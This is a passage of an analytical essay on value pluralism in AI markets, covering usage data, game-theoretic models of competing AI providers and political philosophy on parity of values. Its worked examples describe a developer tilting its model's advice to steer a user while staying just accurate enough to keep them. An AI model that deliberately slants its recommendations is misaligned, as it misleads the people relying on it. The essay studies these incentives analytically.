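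The estimate of the waste is probably too high, however. Open models tend to do better on public benchmarks than on private ones, as CAISI found with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of the open models that looked better than their closed rivals may have been worse in daily use, so customers may have been right to avoid them.

The study also left out the choices that matter most for dissenters. It excluded chatbot subscriptions, which are how most people who pay for AI do so, and fine-tuned models, which include nearly every model that someone has retrained to carry other values.

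### Open models' share and the public

Open models' share of developer traffic has probably risen since Nagle and Yue's study, given the shift towards cheaper models that Sacra reported. But even a doubled share would be weak evidence that people choose open models for their values if most of the new traffic came from companies using them for routine tasks such as sorting invoices.

Developer traffic also measures the amount of text generated, not the number of people using a model. A single company that runs coding agents all night can generate more text than thousands of people asking for recipes. Open models sold under their own names have few users among the public. In March, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults which AI services they had used in the past week, and 31% named ChatGPT, 21% Gemini, 5% Grok and 1% DeepSeek. Some respondents will also have used an open model inside another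 company's app without knowing it.

Public surveys, like the marketplace's records, can miss people who run a retrained model at home, because they would have to choose "other" on a questionnaire. There are probably few such people, but no one has a good count.

### What happens when people sort themselves by values

If people with different convictions move to different models, they may get different information. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that building conservative alternatives to the mainstream chatbots will further polarize an already divided information ecosystem. The worry is reasonable, since people tend to prefer models that agree with them, and models can differ in the facts they mention as well as the opinions they offer. But Brookings tested chatbots, not their users, so its warning is a prediction.

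The effect is probably small for now. Only 13% of American adults get news from chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Voters in the May poll were far more likely to say they would learn about candidates from news articles (68%) or from friends, family and colleagues (62%) than from a chatbot.

Most people who use a partisan chatbot probably use others as well. The percentages for all ten tools in AAPC's survey add up to 285% for Republicans, so the average Republican consultant used nearly three. Among the public, the shares in Ipsos's survey add up to 83%, and only about half of adults use AI in a given week, so the average user has between one and two services. A conservative who asks Grok about immigration and ChatGPT about a spreadsheet hasn't switched entirely to a partisan chatbot, but may now get a narrower range of political information.

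Sorting could also lead people to associate dissent with poor quality. Brookings gave two political quizzes to five mainstream chatbots, as well as Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, and Truth Search, from Donald Trump's Truth Social. It asked every question three times, though Gemini consistently refused to answer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused. Arya gave the most conservative answers, rating Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. But it changed its answer on 42.5% of the questions and sometimes garbled "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly".

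Someone who gives up on Arya because of its mistakes has learned about its engineering, not about conservatism. But if every conservative chatbot they try makes similar mistakes, they may come to expect mistakes from conservative answers. Similarly, people who rely on a leading model for accurate tax advice may give its moral advice more credit than it deserves, which could make its values more influential. None of the surveys described here measured either effect.

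If this association forms, a capable dissenting model should weaken it. Fanar beat every other model in its team's tests on Arab culture, and with Grok 4.6, conservatives had a model near the top of the general rankings. The association would likely do the most damage to groups whose only models are small fine-tunes made by volunteers.

Truth Search cited a handful of conservative outlets in response to every question, but its answers placed it on the left in both quizzes, probably because it runs on the search engine Perplexity. A conservative who switched to it would give up a familiar assistant for almost no gain in agreement. The choice rule depends on a model's actual values, but users can easily assume those values match its brand.

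One reply to these worries is that people normally sort themselves by their values in a pluralistic society. Catholics send their children to Catholic schools, socialists read socialist newspapers, and few people take this as evidence that society has failed to accommodate them. This holds even when the choice involves a sacrifice. Observant Jews often pay more for kosher meat, and parents sometimes accept a religious school with a worse science laboratory. By this reasoning, the role-player who gives up 20 points of capability for a more congenial model is acting on conviction, as they are.

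The reply is convincing for people who switch. It is less convincing for AI than for newspapers, because a general assistant bundles its values with many other services. A reader who takes a Catholic newspaper keeps the same accountant, lawyer and translator. But someone who moves all their work to a Catholic model that lags far behind the leading ones gets worse accounting, legal help and translation, unless they take the trouble to keep two assistants.

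It also leaves out dissenters who stay with the leading models. The programmer shares the role-player's convictions but doesn't use a dissenting model, and neither does the employee whose office chose Gemini. A small audience for dissenting models is therefore poor evidence that few people want them.

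## Can competition serve people whose preferred provider lags?

Most dissenters stay with a leading closed model, but a weaker model with other values could still help them. If the closed model's developer thinks they might switch, it may treat them better even if they never do. Game theorists' results on when this should happen are encouraging for people who can choose between equally capable providers, but much less so for people whose only alternative lags.

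### A market in which no provider shares the user's values

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) modelled one user and several AI providers, each of which wants to influence what the user does. A drug company's medical assistant, for example, might aim to cure patients but also to sell the company's own drugs. The version of the game closest to a real market has four steps:

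1. Each provider commits to a model.
2. The user compares the models and chooses the one that would lead to the best decisions on average.
3. The user talks with that model, which has information the user lacks.
4. The user makes a decision, and everyone gets a payoff that depends on the decision and the facts.

Providers the user didn't choose also get a payoff, because they care about what the user does. Nobody pays for anything in this game, so the providers compete for influence rather than revenue.

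The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs equals the user's payoff plus a constant, to within an error of ε. No single provider has to share the user's goals. Suppose two drug companies each value the patient's recovery plus a bonus when the doctor prescribes their own drug, and the doctor always prescribes one of the two. The average of their payoffs is the patient's recovery plus half a bonus, whichever drug the doctor picks, so it ranks the two drugs exactly as the doctor would.

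Collina and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the user does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned provider. On a scale from 0 to 1, the user loses at most 2ε in every Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no provider could gain by changing its model while the others keep theirs.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose the pastor is choosing speakers for the youth meetings, half of the candidates would suit the group, and two models each predict which ones with 90% accuracy. The pastor and both developers each get a point for every right decision. One developer also gets a point whenever the pastor invites someone, and the other whenever the pastor turns someone down.

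For each candidate, the developers' payoffs add up to 1 plus twice the pastor's accuracy. If that accuracy were below 0.9, the developers would average less than 2.8 points in total, so at least one would average less than 1.4. Either developer could average 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 points by winning the pastor over with an honest model, so the one getting less would switch. The pastor must therefore be right 90% of the time, even though both developers would have liked to tilt the decisions.

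The argument fails if every provider leans the same way. If both developers had wanted more invitations, no average of their payoffs would have cancelled the bias. Religious users may well be in this position, since the leading models share a secular default. A model that leaned the other way could fix this, even if it were much stricter than the pastor, because a small weight on a strong bias can cancel a large weight on a mild one. So a dissenting model might help people who would never want its values.

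### Many users with different values

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extended the game to many users who want different things. In their personalised game, a provider can offer each user a different model, much as a chatbot with a memory adapts to its owner. In their anonymous game, which they use to represent open weights, a provider must offer everyone the same model.

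The 2026 paper uses two conditions. Weak Market Alignment requires that each provider's payoff splits into a separate part for each user, and that each user's payoff is a combination of the parts about that user:

P_j ≈ Σ_i λ_ji F_ji(a_i, y) + c_j

U_i ≈ Σ_j w_ji F_ji(a_i, y) + c_i

P_j is provider j's payoff and U_i is user i's. F_ji measures how much provider j likes user i's decision a_i when the facts are y, and λ_ji is how much provider j cares about that user. The weights λ and w can't be negative, and the c terms are constants. The condition only has to hold for some group of providers, so it still holds if others enter the market.

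Strong Market Alignment requires each provider in the group to want its users to do well by their own standards, though it may care about some users more than others:

P_j ≈ Σ_i λ_ji U_i(a_i, y) + c_j

In the personalised game, the weak condition is enough to bring every user close to a benchmark payoff in every equilibrium, because a provider can make one neglected user a better offer without changing anything for the rest. If the providers' payoffs split exactly, each user falls short of that benchmark by at most twice the error in the second equation.

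In the anonymous game, the weak condition can hold while everyone does badly. The paper proves this with an abstract example, recast here as an election. Suppose a left-wing and a right-wing company both know which of ten buildings is the polling station, and their models serve one left-wing and one right-wing voter. A voter gets 1 point for finding the polling station, 0.2 for staying at home and 0 for going to the wrong building. Each company gets 1 point if its own side's voter finds the polling station and 2 points if the other side's voter stays at home.

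If neither model reveals the address, a guess is worth only 0.1 points, so both voters stay at home and each company gets 2 points. A company that revealed the address would inform both voters and get 1 point, so neither does. With personalised models, each company would tell the voter on its own side, and both would vote.

The anonymous game can lead to silence, the bad outcome, but it doesn't have to. If both models already gave the address, neither company could change anything by withdrawing it, so both models giving it is also an equilibrium.

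The strong condition rules out the bad outcome, provided the models can pass on everything they know. Each user then loses at most 2ε/λ*, where λ* is the largest weight that any provider in the group puts on that user. The guarantee is therefore weak for users to whom no provider gives much weight. Collina and colleagues also show that adding a single user whom a provider wants to keep uninformed can remove the guarantee for everyone else. In the personalised game, existing users keep their guarantee when new users arrive.

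It is fair to treat an open model as anonymous in the form its developer publishes, but anyone can retrain it for a particular group, which brings back some personalisation. Retraining can't easily add knowledge that the developer left out, however. The paper also doesn't analyse a mixed market, in which closed models adapt to each user and open ones don't. Its proof for the personalised game requires every provider in the aligned group to be able to change its offer to one user alone, so the proof doesn't apply if one of them only publishes weights.

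### A test on survey answers

Collina and colleagues checked both conditions against OpinionQA, a dataset that pairs Americans' answers to Pew surveys with answers from nine language models. Demographic groups represented users, and the models represented providers. A group's payoff from an answer was the share of its members who chose it, and a model's payoff was the probability that it would give that answer. They used a 2017 survey on gender and health and a 2021 survey on the economy and democracy, fitting the weights on four-fifths of the questions and measuring the error on the rest.

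For the weak condition, combinations of models matched the groups' opinions better than the best single model did, and the match improved with more models. Very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest political group to match, and the hardest groups generally had errors 5–20% above their category's average.

The strong condition was harder to meet, with errors roughly 30–40% larger. Its guarantee also depends on 1/λ*, which measures how poorly the providers cover a group. Among political groups, 1/λ* for the worst-covered group was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. An error of 0.01 would weaken the guarantee by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the first case and make it meaningless in the second. Adding one or two models cut 1/λ* by orders of magnitude.

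For religion, a typical set needed four or five models before coverage stabilized, compared with about three for politics. The best single model scored 20–30, so the same error of 0.01 would mean a loss of 0.4–0.6. Mormon and Jewish respondents depended heavily on particular models.

These results show that a varied market can cover opinions no single model holds, but not that today's market does. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and they answered questions rather than competing for users. The theorems also depend on the largest error across all decisions, while the test measured the typical error. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that a small typical error is necessary for the guarantee but not sufficient.

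### What a lag does to the guarantee

The 2025 paper assumes that all providers have the same information, so none can lag. The 2026 paper allows differences and accounts for them in its benchmark, which is the payoff a user would get from a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information shared by everyone in the aligned group. Information counts as shared if each provider in the group could produce it, or an equally reliable imitation of it, from what that provider knows.

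The effect of a lag follows from these definitions, although neither paper states it. Suppose the closed model still judges speakers with 90% accuracy, but the model that leans towards turning them down now comes from a church and lags. The church's model works from a copy of the closed model's judgements with a random quarter reversed, so it is right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. The closed model could imitate the church's by reversing a random quarter of its own judgements, but the church's model cannot imitate the closed one. The shared information is therefore the 70% version, and the guarantee falls to 70%.

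The pastor may end up with a closed model that is no more accurate than the church's. The closed developer can have its model approve half of the speakers it rates as unsuitable. This raises invitations from 50% to 75% of candidates and lowers the pastor's accuracy to 70%, the same as with the church's model. If the pastor stays with the closed model in a tie, its developer averages 1.45 points, compared with 1.4 for honest recommendations. The church can't win the pastor back because 70% is the best it can offer.

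| Alternative to the closed model | Pastor's guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Church model with 70% accuracy | 70% |
| Rival with 90% accuracy and the opposite bias | 90% |

With no alternative, the closed model can recommend every speaker, and the pastor does no better than by tossing a coin. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied such a lone provider more generally. Their user guesses yes-or-no facts, and the provider wants as many guesses of "yes" as possible. The user gains nothing from the provider's advice when the facts are unrelated, and can do better when they are related, but at most 1.5 times as well as by guessing alone.

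A lagging model is therefore worth having in this example, even though the pastor never uses it. If the church improved its model from 70% to 80%, the closed developer would have to give the pastor 80% too. But if the closed model improved from 90% to 95% and the church's did not, the pastor would stay at 70%, because the closed developer could and would tilt its recommendations further without losing the pastor.

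This is the worst case. If an extra invitation were worth only half a point to the closed developer, honesty would be its best strategy, and the pastor would get 90% accuracy even without a competitor. The guarantee matters when a developer cares a lot about steering people, or when its model has a bias that nobody has corrected.

The lag also matters only if meeting the condition requires the lagging model. If two frontier models already have opposite biases, they can form the aligned group by themselves and the benchmark stays at 90%. Grok may make this possible on some political questions, such as migration. On religion, the leading models lean the same way, so the group would probably need a lagging model.

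A weaker model may also have information that frontier models lack. Fanar, for example, could be ahead on Arab culture but far behind in mathematics. The information the models share is then less than what either has, so the guarantee is lower than what the user could get from the better model on each subject. In practice, a user could still take different questions to different models, but this version of the game doesn't allow that.

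### How credible is the threat to leave?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that serves them badly by leaving (exit) or by staying and complaining (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work. Exit puts pressure on a company by reducing its revenue, and the possibility of exit makes the company take complaints more seriously. In the pastor's case, the threat of exit worked without anyone carrying it out, so a dissenting model with few users may still do some good.

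The strength of a user's threat to leave depends on how good the alternative is, minus the burden of switching to it. If switching were as unwelcome to the pastor as losing 10 percentage points of accuracy, the closed developer could let accuracy fall to 60% before the pastor left for the church's model. If the burden were 20 points, the church's model would offer no protection, while a rival at the frontier would still guarantee 70%. A switching burden that is tolerable when competing models are equally good can therefore remove the whole benefit of a lagging one.

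Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that users who switch providers lose their conversation history and personal settings, which they can't easily take with them. Personalisation therefore lets a provider make a user a better offer, but the history it relies on also makes it harder for that user to leave.

Some customers do leave. Taboga cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. On the marketplace OpenRouter, the share of text handled by the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in one week of January 2026 to 23% in a week of July. But total traffic grew so fast that their own traffic still nearly tripled. A company that loses share while its sales grow quickly may feel little competitive pressure. Price also probably mattered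 far more than values to most of these customers.

Investors reacted as if open competition threatened other open developers most. Around the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in Zhipu AI, the maker of the GLM models, fell 35.1%, and those in MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, 17.1%. Futures tied to OpenAI fell 5.0% and those tied to Anthropic 1.8%. Taboga warns that other news, including fighting between the US and Iran, also moved prices in those days. But the pattern fits the view that customers of the leading companies are buying a whole service, which published weights can't replace. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3, so some people ready to switch had to wait if they wanted to buy from Moonshot itself.

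When dissatisfied customers can leave, a provider can also face less pressure to improve. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers most likely to complain had left, and the government covered the railways' losses. Something similar could happen if the dissenters with the strongest convictions all moved to lagging models. The closed companies would lose little revenue, and the dissenters who remained would be the least likely to press for change.

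### What closed laboratories have changed

Open models seem to have changed what closed laboratories offer. After DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released its GPT-OSS open-weight models, which Taboga sees as part of a wider response by American companies. He gives Google's Gemma as another example, but Google had begun publishing Gemma models before R1, so competition from DeepSeek can explain only the later ones. American laboratories responded to Kimi K3 with a quick series of new products.

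These responses concerned openness and products. There is no comparably clear case of a closed laboratory changing its model's moral or religious defaults because users were leaving for an open model. GPT-OSS does give dissenters new models to retrain, which may matter more to them than a change in ChatGPT's defaults would.

Some theory suggests that customers who can leave get a better deal on the same product. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes an established developer that sets its price and its degree of openness partly to keep a business customer from later moving to a newcomer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), open-weight alternatives improve the bargaining position of the firms that buy AI but do not change the provider's investment in safety. That result assumes the open model behaves like the provider's own, so it may not hold when people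 would leave for a model with different values.

Competition can also make products more alike. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites Raghavan's finding that competing AI systems tend to produce similar content, though stronger competition can counteract this. Taboga expects companies to set themselves apart partly through their models' style and behaviour. A company might therefore offer a religious or socialist version of its model to win customers. But if its main rivals share its outlook, and the only model with a different one is much weaker, the company can keep most customers who disagree with that outlook without offering them another version.

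### Judging quality, keeping commitments and finding enough providers

Both papers by Collina and colleagues assume that users know how each model behaves and draw the right conclusions from what it tells them. Real users often can't do this. In Anthropic's market, for example, people with weaker agents didn't notice that their agents were weaker. The pastor would have to learn that the closed model approves too many speakers, but an evening with an unsuitable speaker could easily look like bad luck. If the pastor can't tell 50% accuracy from 70%, the closed developer has no reason to provide 70% rather than 50%.

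Collina and colleagues partly relax this assumption. They show that a user who usually, but not always, picks the better option can still do nearly as well as with an aligned provider. However, they assume that this user consults every model, reports honestly to each and interprets the answers correctly. The result therefore covers people who choose carelessly, but not those whom a model has misled about its own quality.

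The providers also have to keep their commitments. Collina and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a model's weights are expensive to train and fixed once it is in use. A downloaded model does stay fixed, but a closed developer can win customers with an honest model and change it after they have come to rely on it. This gives open weights an advantage that partly makes up for their anonymity. The researchers expect that agents that keep changing as people use them will need a theory that doesn't assume commitment.

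Finally, the market needs enough providers with different aims. In small simulations with up to six providers, Collina and colleagues found that adding a second provider usually made the user much better off, and that the user's worst possible outcome tended to improve as more joined. This suggests that even a small market can help users, but a new provider helps only if its biases differ from those of the existing ones. A religious minority whose views only one developer's models reflect would lose its guarantee if that developer stopped competing, however many secular models remained.

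## Does pluralism require a choice of values at every level of capability?

A lagging model can win its users better treatment from the leading developers, but people who call for pluralism are usually also making a claim about how a society should treat those who disagree with its most powerful institutions. Three political philosophers help clarify what that claim requires. Chandran Kukathas's work supports the availability view, Joseph Raz's supports the sufficiency view, and John Rawls's supports the parity view. None of them was writing about AI, and Rawls wanted something like parity only in politics. Together, their arguments suggest that parity is necessary for some contests and public decisions but not for most tasks.

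### Freedom to leave

Kukathas starts from the fact that people disagree about how to live, and he mostly advises them to leave one another alone. Norton explains the metaphor behind Kukathas's book *The Liberal Archipelago* in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021). A liberal society is the sea, and associations such as churches are islands in it. Each association sets its own rules, and members who won't comply must leave. People can start new islands and move between them. Norton points out that this freedom is valuable even to people who don't care about freedom for its own sake, because it lets them live by their beliefs alongside others who share them.

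An AI laboratory is also an island in Kukathas's sense. Anthropic's staff may build a model with the character they think best, and Gloo's may build a Christian one. The principle behind a law forcing Anthropic to sell a Calvinist version of Claude could also justify forcing Gloo to sell an atheist model. The pastor who dislikes an assistant's secular advice is free to leave. Open weights make leaving easier than it is in most of Kukathas's cases, because people can take a copy of the model with them, while someone who quits a religious commune usually has to leave the farm behind.

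Kukathas (2001), in *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?*, imagines two societies that both forbid people to start using force against others. In the Federation of Liberty, communities leave each other alone, even when some of them repress their own members. In the Union of Liberty, every community must respect its members' liberty, so a central court has to rule on what liberty means and who may step in to protect it. Kukathas prefers the Federation because he expects the most powerful groups to capture that court. He admits, though, that the Federation might contain very little liberty and could even tolerate slavery.

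An agency responsible for securing parity would resemble the Union's court. It would have to decide which value profiles deserve a frontier model, and whether a model sold as socialist really is. The American order against "woke" AI shows that a government will readily supply its own definition of neutrality. Dissenters seldom control the government, so they have good reason to fear such definitions.

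By Kukathas's standard, the pastor already has all the pluralism anyone can demand. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, object that people need the capability to leave as well as a right to leave without coercion. For a member of a closed sect, that might mean some education and a place to live. The pastor needs a computer or a hosting account, a little technical skill and a Christian model that is competent at parish work, and only the model is hard to get.

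Leaving also achieves less here than it does on Kukathas's islands. Someone who quits a strict church no longer has to obey its elders, but a pastor who gives up frontier models still has to deal with the models other people use. The landlord might use one to negotiate the rent on the church hall, and the county might use one to summarise objections to the church's plans. LaCroix separates the people who build, sell or use an AI system from the people it affects, and thinks misalignment matters most when these are different people. The freedom to leave protects users but does little for people affected by a model that someone else chose.

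Developers' liberty is a strong reason not to force any company to build a particular model, but it doesn't show that the resulting market is pluralist. If every baker in a town freely decides to bake white bread, they have wronged nobody, but people who want rye still can't buy it.

### Enough options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz set out three conditions for autonomy, which *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists as appropriate mental abilities, independence and an adequate range of options. Raz illustrated the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit that holds enough food and water to keep him alive. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, assumes that the man is there through bad luck and that nobody pushed or tricked him. The man still can't lead a life of his own, because the choices left to him are trivial. So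 on Raz's view, unlike Kukathas's, dissenters can lack something important even if no one has used force against them.

Raz also offered a test of whether someone's options are adequate. The options must allow the person, throughout life, to exercise all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to exercise, and to decline to develop any of them. He had in mind the drives to move around, use our bodies and senses, engage our imagination and affections, and occupy our minds. The test doesn't depend on what other people have, so a woman with three good careers open to her has an adequate choice even if her neighbour has thirty.

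The sufficiency view is strongest if the pastor finds a Christian model that lags by a year but can discuss a sermon, suggest readings and help think through a couple's troubles. The pastor then has adequate options for the ministry, and the existence of a more capable secular model doesn't make them less adequate.

But the test may be too easy to pass. People led autonomous lives in 2015 without any chatbot, so a dissenter with no AI might pass it. Wall makes a similar complaint about the Old Order Amish, whose community seems to satisfy the test but, he thinks, doesn't support autonomy. Raz could reply that adequacy depends on the society, since he wrote that culture trains and channels our drives. Once employers and courts expect everyone to have a capable assistant, a person without one may have fewer real options than they would have had in 2015.

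Wall's other, more fundamental objection is that a general list of human drives leaves out what particular people have already built their lives around. He calls an option vital if someone needs it to go on living the life they have chosen. His example is a family farmer whom more efficient competitors are driving out of business. The farmer could take other jobs, but after decades on the farm, none is a good substitute.

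AI could put some dissenters in the farmer's position. An adviser who has spent twenty years investing people's savings according to Islamic law might rely on a model that understands the religious rules but is a year out of date, while rival funds give their research to frontier agents. If the adviser's fund keeps earning lower returns, its clients will leave. Plenty of other work would not be enough to make the adviser's options adequate. The adviser needs a model about as good as the rivals', so sufficiency in such a contest requires something close to parity.

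However, Wall distinguishes an interest in an option from a claim to it. An interest becomes a claim only if it is weighty enough to justify imposing duties on others. A society may reasonably decide that saving family farms costs too much, but Wall thinks it should then admit that some farmers no longer have what they need to live on their own terms. Similarly, a society could refuse to pay for a frontier model that follows Islamic law, but it should admit that the adviser has lost something.

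### Roughly equal influence

Rawls's 1981 lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* distinguishes a liberty from its worth. Everyone may have the same right to travel or publish, but a rich person can do more with it. Rawls generally accepts this inequality if it leaves the worst-off people with more means than any other arrangement would. Someone could defend today's AI market on the same grounds if the money that closed developers earn also speeds up the development of the open models that dissenters use.

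He makes an exception for political liberties, such as the rights to vote and stand for office. These must have what he calls their fair value, meaning that their worth to all citizens must be roughly equal, or at least equal enough that everyone has a fair opportunity to hold office and influence decisions. One reason is that politics has limited space. An official can read only so many submissions, so people with greater means can crowd out the rest, whereas one congregation's prayers leave just as much room for another's. Another reason is that political decisions set the rules for everything else.

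Rawls applied this to campaign money. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending, partly because it held that government may not restrict some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others. Rawls thought the decision was a serious mistake. In his words, "Formal equality is not enough," because wealthy people who share political aims can control elections without bribing anyone.

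Capable AI agents could have much the same effect as campaign money. Suppose the pastor's church wants to open a night shelter, and the county is taking comments on a zoning plan that would forbid it. A property company's frontier agents read every earlier ruling, draft hundreds of detailed submissions and answer each objection overnight. The church's Christian model writes one decent letter. The church has the same right to comment as the company but less chance of influencing the decision. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-resourced groups could overwhelm public consultations in this way.

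The church could instead hire frontier agents and tell them to argue for the shelter, since the leading models will write one-sided texts on most political questions. So fair value mainly requires that dissenters can afford frontier models. It requires frontier models with other values only when an agent makes choices that its user can't foresee or check, such as which demands to give up during long talks with the county's planners.

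Rawls also argued against extending the guarantee beyond politics. He thought that equalising everyone's income and other means would be irrational, because society would lose the benefits of efficiency and organisation. Guaranteeing everyone a fixed bundle of means would be unnecessary, because his principles already do as much as possible for the worst-off. And giving people more because their convictions are expensive would be socially divisive. His example is a religion that requires its members to make distant pilgrimages or build magnificent cathedrals. If the state paid for these, members of less demanding faiths would resent it.

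A dissenter who wants a frontier model may not be like the cathedral builder. The secular liberal already has a frontier model with congenial defaults, and the Baptist is asking for the same thing. But the size of the group matters. Suppose it costs $10 million to adapt a frontier model to one set of values and test it. That is 50 cents each for a faith with 20 million users but $2,000 each for a sect of 5,000, whose request starts to resemble the cathedral builder's.

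Anyone who extends Rawls's guarantee to AI also has to supply part of the reasoning behind it. *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?* (2020) notes that Rawls never clearly set out the argument for fair value, and reconstructs it from two separate strands in his work.

### The parity argument

The case for full parity goes further than Rawls did. It has three premises and a conclusion:

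1. People can achieve some important outcomes only with a frontier model.
2. No frontier model has the dissenters' values, so dissenters must either give up those outcomes or pursue them through a model whose values they reject.
3. A pluralist society does not put that price on dissent.
4. Therefore, a society whose frontier models all share one value profile is not pluralist, however many other values its lagging models offer.

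Kukathas's followers would reject premise 3. In their view nobody has imposed a disadvantage on dissenters, because the lag results from thousands of free decisions by developers, investors and customers. Raz's followers would accept only a weaker version, that the disadvantage is wrong if it leaves dissenters without an adequate range of options. They would add that few of the outcomes in premise 1 are needed for an autonomous life.

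Someone could reject premise 2 by arguing that instructions are enough to make a closed model work as a Baptist or a socialist would. The evidence supports that claim for short pieces of writing but doesn't settle it for long tasks. Someone who expects open models to catch up could accept that premise 1 is true today but deny that it stays true of any given outcome for long.

Premise 3 needs the most defence, because dissenters in pluralist societies routinely face disadvantages. A pacifist can't have a career as an army officer, and kosher meat costs more than other meat because kosher butchers have extra work to do. But those disadvantages come from the convictions themselves. A Baptist who moves all their work to a lagging Baptist model will get worse bookkeeping, which nothing in Baptist belief implies.

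A defender of parity can therefore limit premise 3 to losses that have nothing to do with the conviction. This helps, but someone still has to pay to retrain and test a Baptist model, and that expense is much like the butcher's. The lag is harder to justify this way, especially if a closed developer could adapt its best model cheaply and hasn't bothered.

### What media regulation suggests

Governments faced a similar problem with broadcasting, where a few channels reached most of the public. In *NIT S.R.L. v. The Republic of Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Moldova's decision to revoke a television channel's licence after the channel repeatedly broke a legal duty to keep its news bulletins politically balanced.

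The court distinguished internal from external pluralism, and the distinction also fits AI. University of Milano-Bicocca's *NIT S.r.l. c. Repubblica di Moldavia* summarises internal pluralism as the media's openness to a country's different political and cultural currents, and external pluralism as having many voices, so that a few companies don't dominate the market. The court held that judges should consider the two together, since plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. For example, a partisan channel does less harm if it has twenty rivals than if it has one.

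Pluralism can exist within one model or across models. If the leading assistants all have secular defaults, competing models with other outlooks could make up for that lack of variety. Whether lagging models can do this depends on how we measure pluralism.

Media regulators have long had to distinguish what is available from what people see and hear. A town with fifty radio stations offers plenty of choice, but its radio market is still close to a monopoly if one station has 95% of the listeners. AI looks similar. Hugging Face has models for many convictions, but hardly any Americans name an open-weight model when pollsters ask what they use. Open models' lag in capability makes this worse, because people who do find a dissenting model get a poorer service.

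Low reach isn't always a failure of pluralism. If nearly everyone in the town has tried the other stations and prefers the big one, a regulator has little to correct. But many people have never knowingly compared two AI models' values, so their habits are weaker evidence of what they would choose.

The court's approach suggests a standard below full parity. Leading models should offer more diversity themselves when dissenting models reach fewer people. Their developers would need to make it easy for users to choose a Catholic or socialist outlook that lasts, and tell them the option exists. The pastor would then not need a rival frontier model, as long as the leading model kept the requested outlook over long tasks.

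The court's distinction applies to AI more neatly than its legal reasoning does. Media Azi, a Moldovan outlet, quotes the court as accepting Moldova's rather strict policy because the case arose before digital television, when the country had very few national frequencies. A government that hands out scarce frequencies can reasonably attach conditions. Frontier models are also scarce, but because they are expensive to train, and their developers hold no comparable licence. The dissenting judges, in an opinion that Lexploria reproduces, complained that the court had paid too little attention to how much broadcasting has changed in the digital era. That objection is even stronger against applying the ruling to AI.

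An assistant's values also come bundled with many services that a television channel can't provide, so the media analogy understates what dissenters lose when they hand over their work to a weaker agent. A regulator can record a news bulletin and check its balance, but a model has millions of private conversations and may answer each user differently. The analogy works best for news and political information.

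### Objections to parity

Critics of equality often point out that one can achieve it by making some people worse off and nobody better off, which they call levelling down. In the hypothetical market of five models, a government could ban the two closed models, Alder and Beech. The best secular and Christian models would then be nearly equal, at 80 and 79. But the Christian model would be no better than before, and the best model available to Alder's users would score 20 points lower. Such a ban would be absurd for translation or medical research.

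Leveling down would be less absurd in contests, because a user's position improves when the other side gets weaker. Limits on campaign spending level down in this way, and Rawls defended them. Pattison and colleagues discuss a narrower remedy, in which agents carry credentials so that they deal only with agents of similar capability. The property company could still use its frontier agents to design buildings but would have to use a weaker one in talks with the church. Pattison and colleagues doubt that a solution will come easily. The company would also have a motive to prepare its arguments with the stronger agents beforehand. Sharp and colleagues warn that general caps on agents' power could hold back innovation.

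Defenders of parity can also admit that pluralism is one good among several. A society with a secular frontier model and a lagging Christian one may be less pluralist than a society with no frontier model, but still be a better place to live.

A second difficulty is that nobody could build a frontier model for every outlook. There are 120 ways to rank the five moral values that Mitic and colleagues studied. Adding yes-or-no positions on ten political issues gives 120 × 1,024, or 122,880, possible profiles. Combining them all into one model won't work either. LaCroix argues that the set of values people share shrinks rapidly as more people are included, until only abstractions such as fairness are left, which are too vague to guide a system.

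Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing cultures. He contrasts the Chinese rule that generated text must embody "core socialist values" with OpenAI's early hope that AI would extend individual human wills. He also quotes Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral as saying that French values differ from American ones in subtle but important ways. On Swedish policy questions, though, Mistral's model mostly agreed with the American models, so building models in more countries won't automatically produce more profiles.

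The parity view can require only that the choice of values be no narrower at the frontier than at lower levels of capability, without requiring a model for everyone. If people have already made a Reformed Protestant model and an Arab one at lower levels, that shows some demand for them, and frontier versions of these would take priority over models for the other 122,000 profiles. But a society could satisfy this requirement by discouraging the lagging models, so the requirement has to be combined with the freedom to build new ones, which the availability view protects.

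If a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, nobody should be able to escape its safety limits by claiming to hold different values. Raz's theory allows such limits because he held that autonomy requires only morally acceptable options. But that principle could justify too many restrictions, since a hostile majority might call a minority's whole way of life unacceptable.

Rawls offers a more careful test in his discussion of campaign rules. He would allow a regulation if it favours no political doctrine, puts no undue burden on any group, and no known alternative works as well while restricting people considerably less. A ban on instructions for making nerve agents easily passes this test, but a ban on "extreme religious advice" would fail the first condition. Parity in values is therefore compatible with common safety limits, though it becomes riskier if it depends on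 publishing the weights of frontier models.

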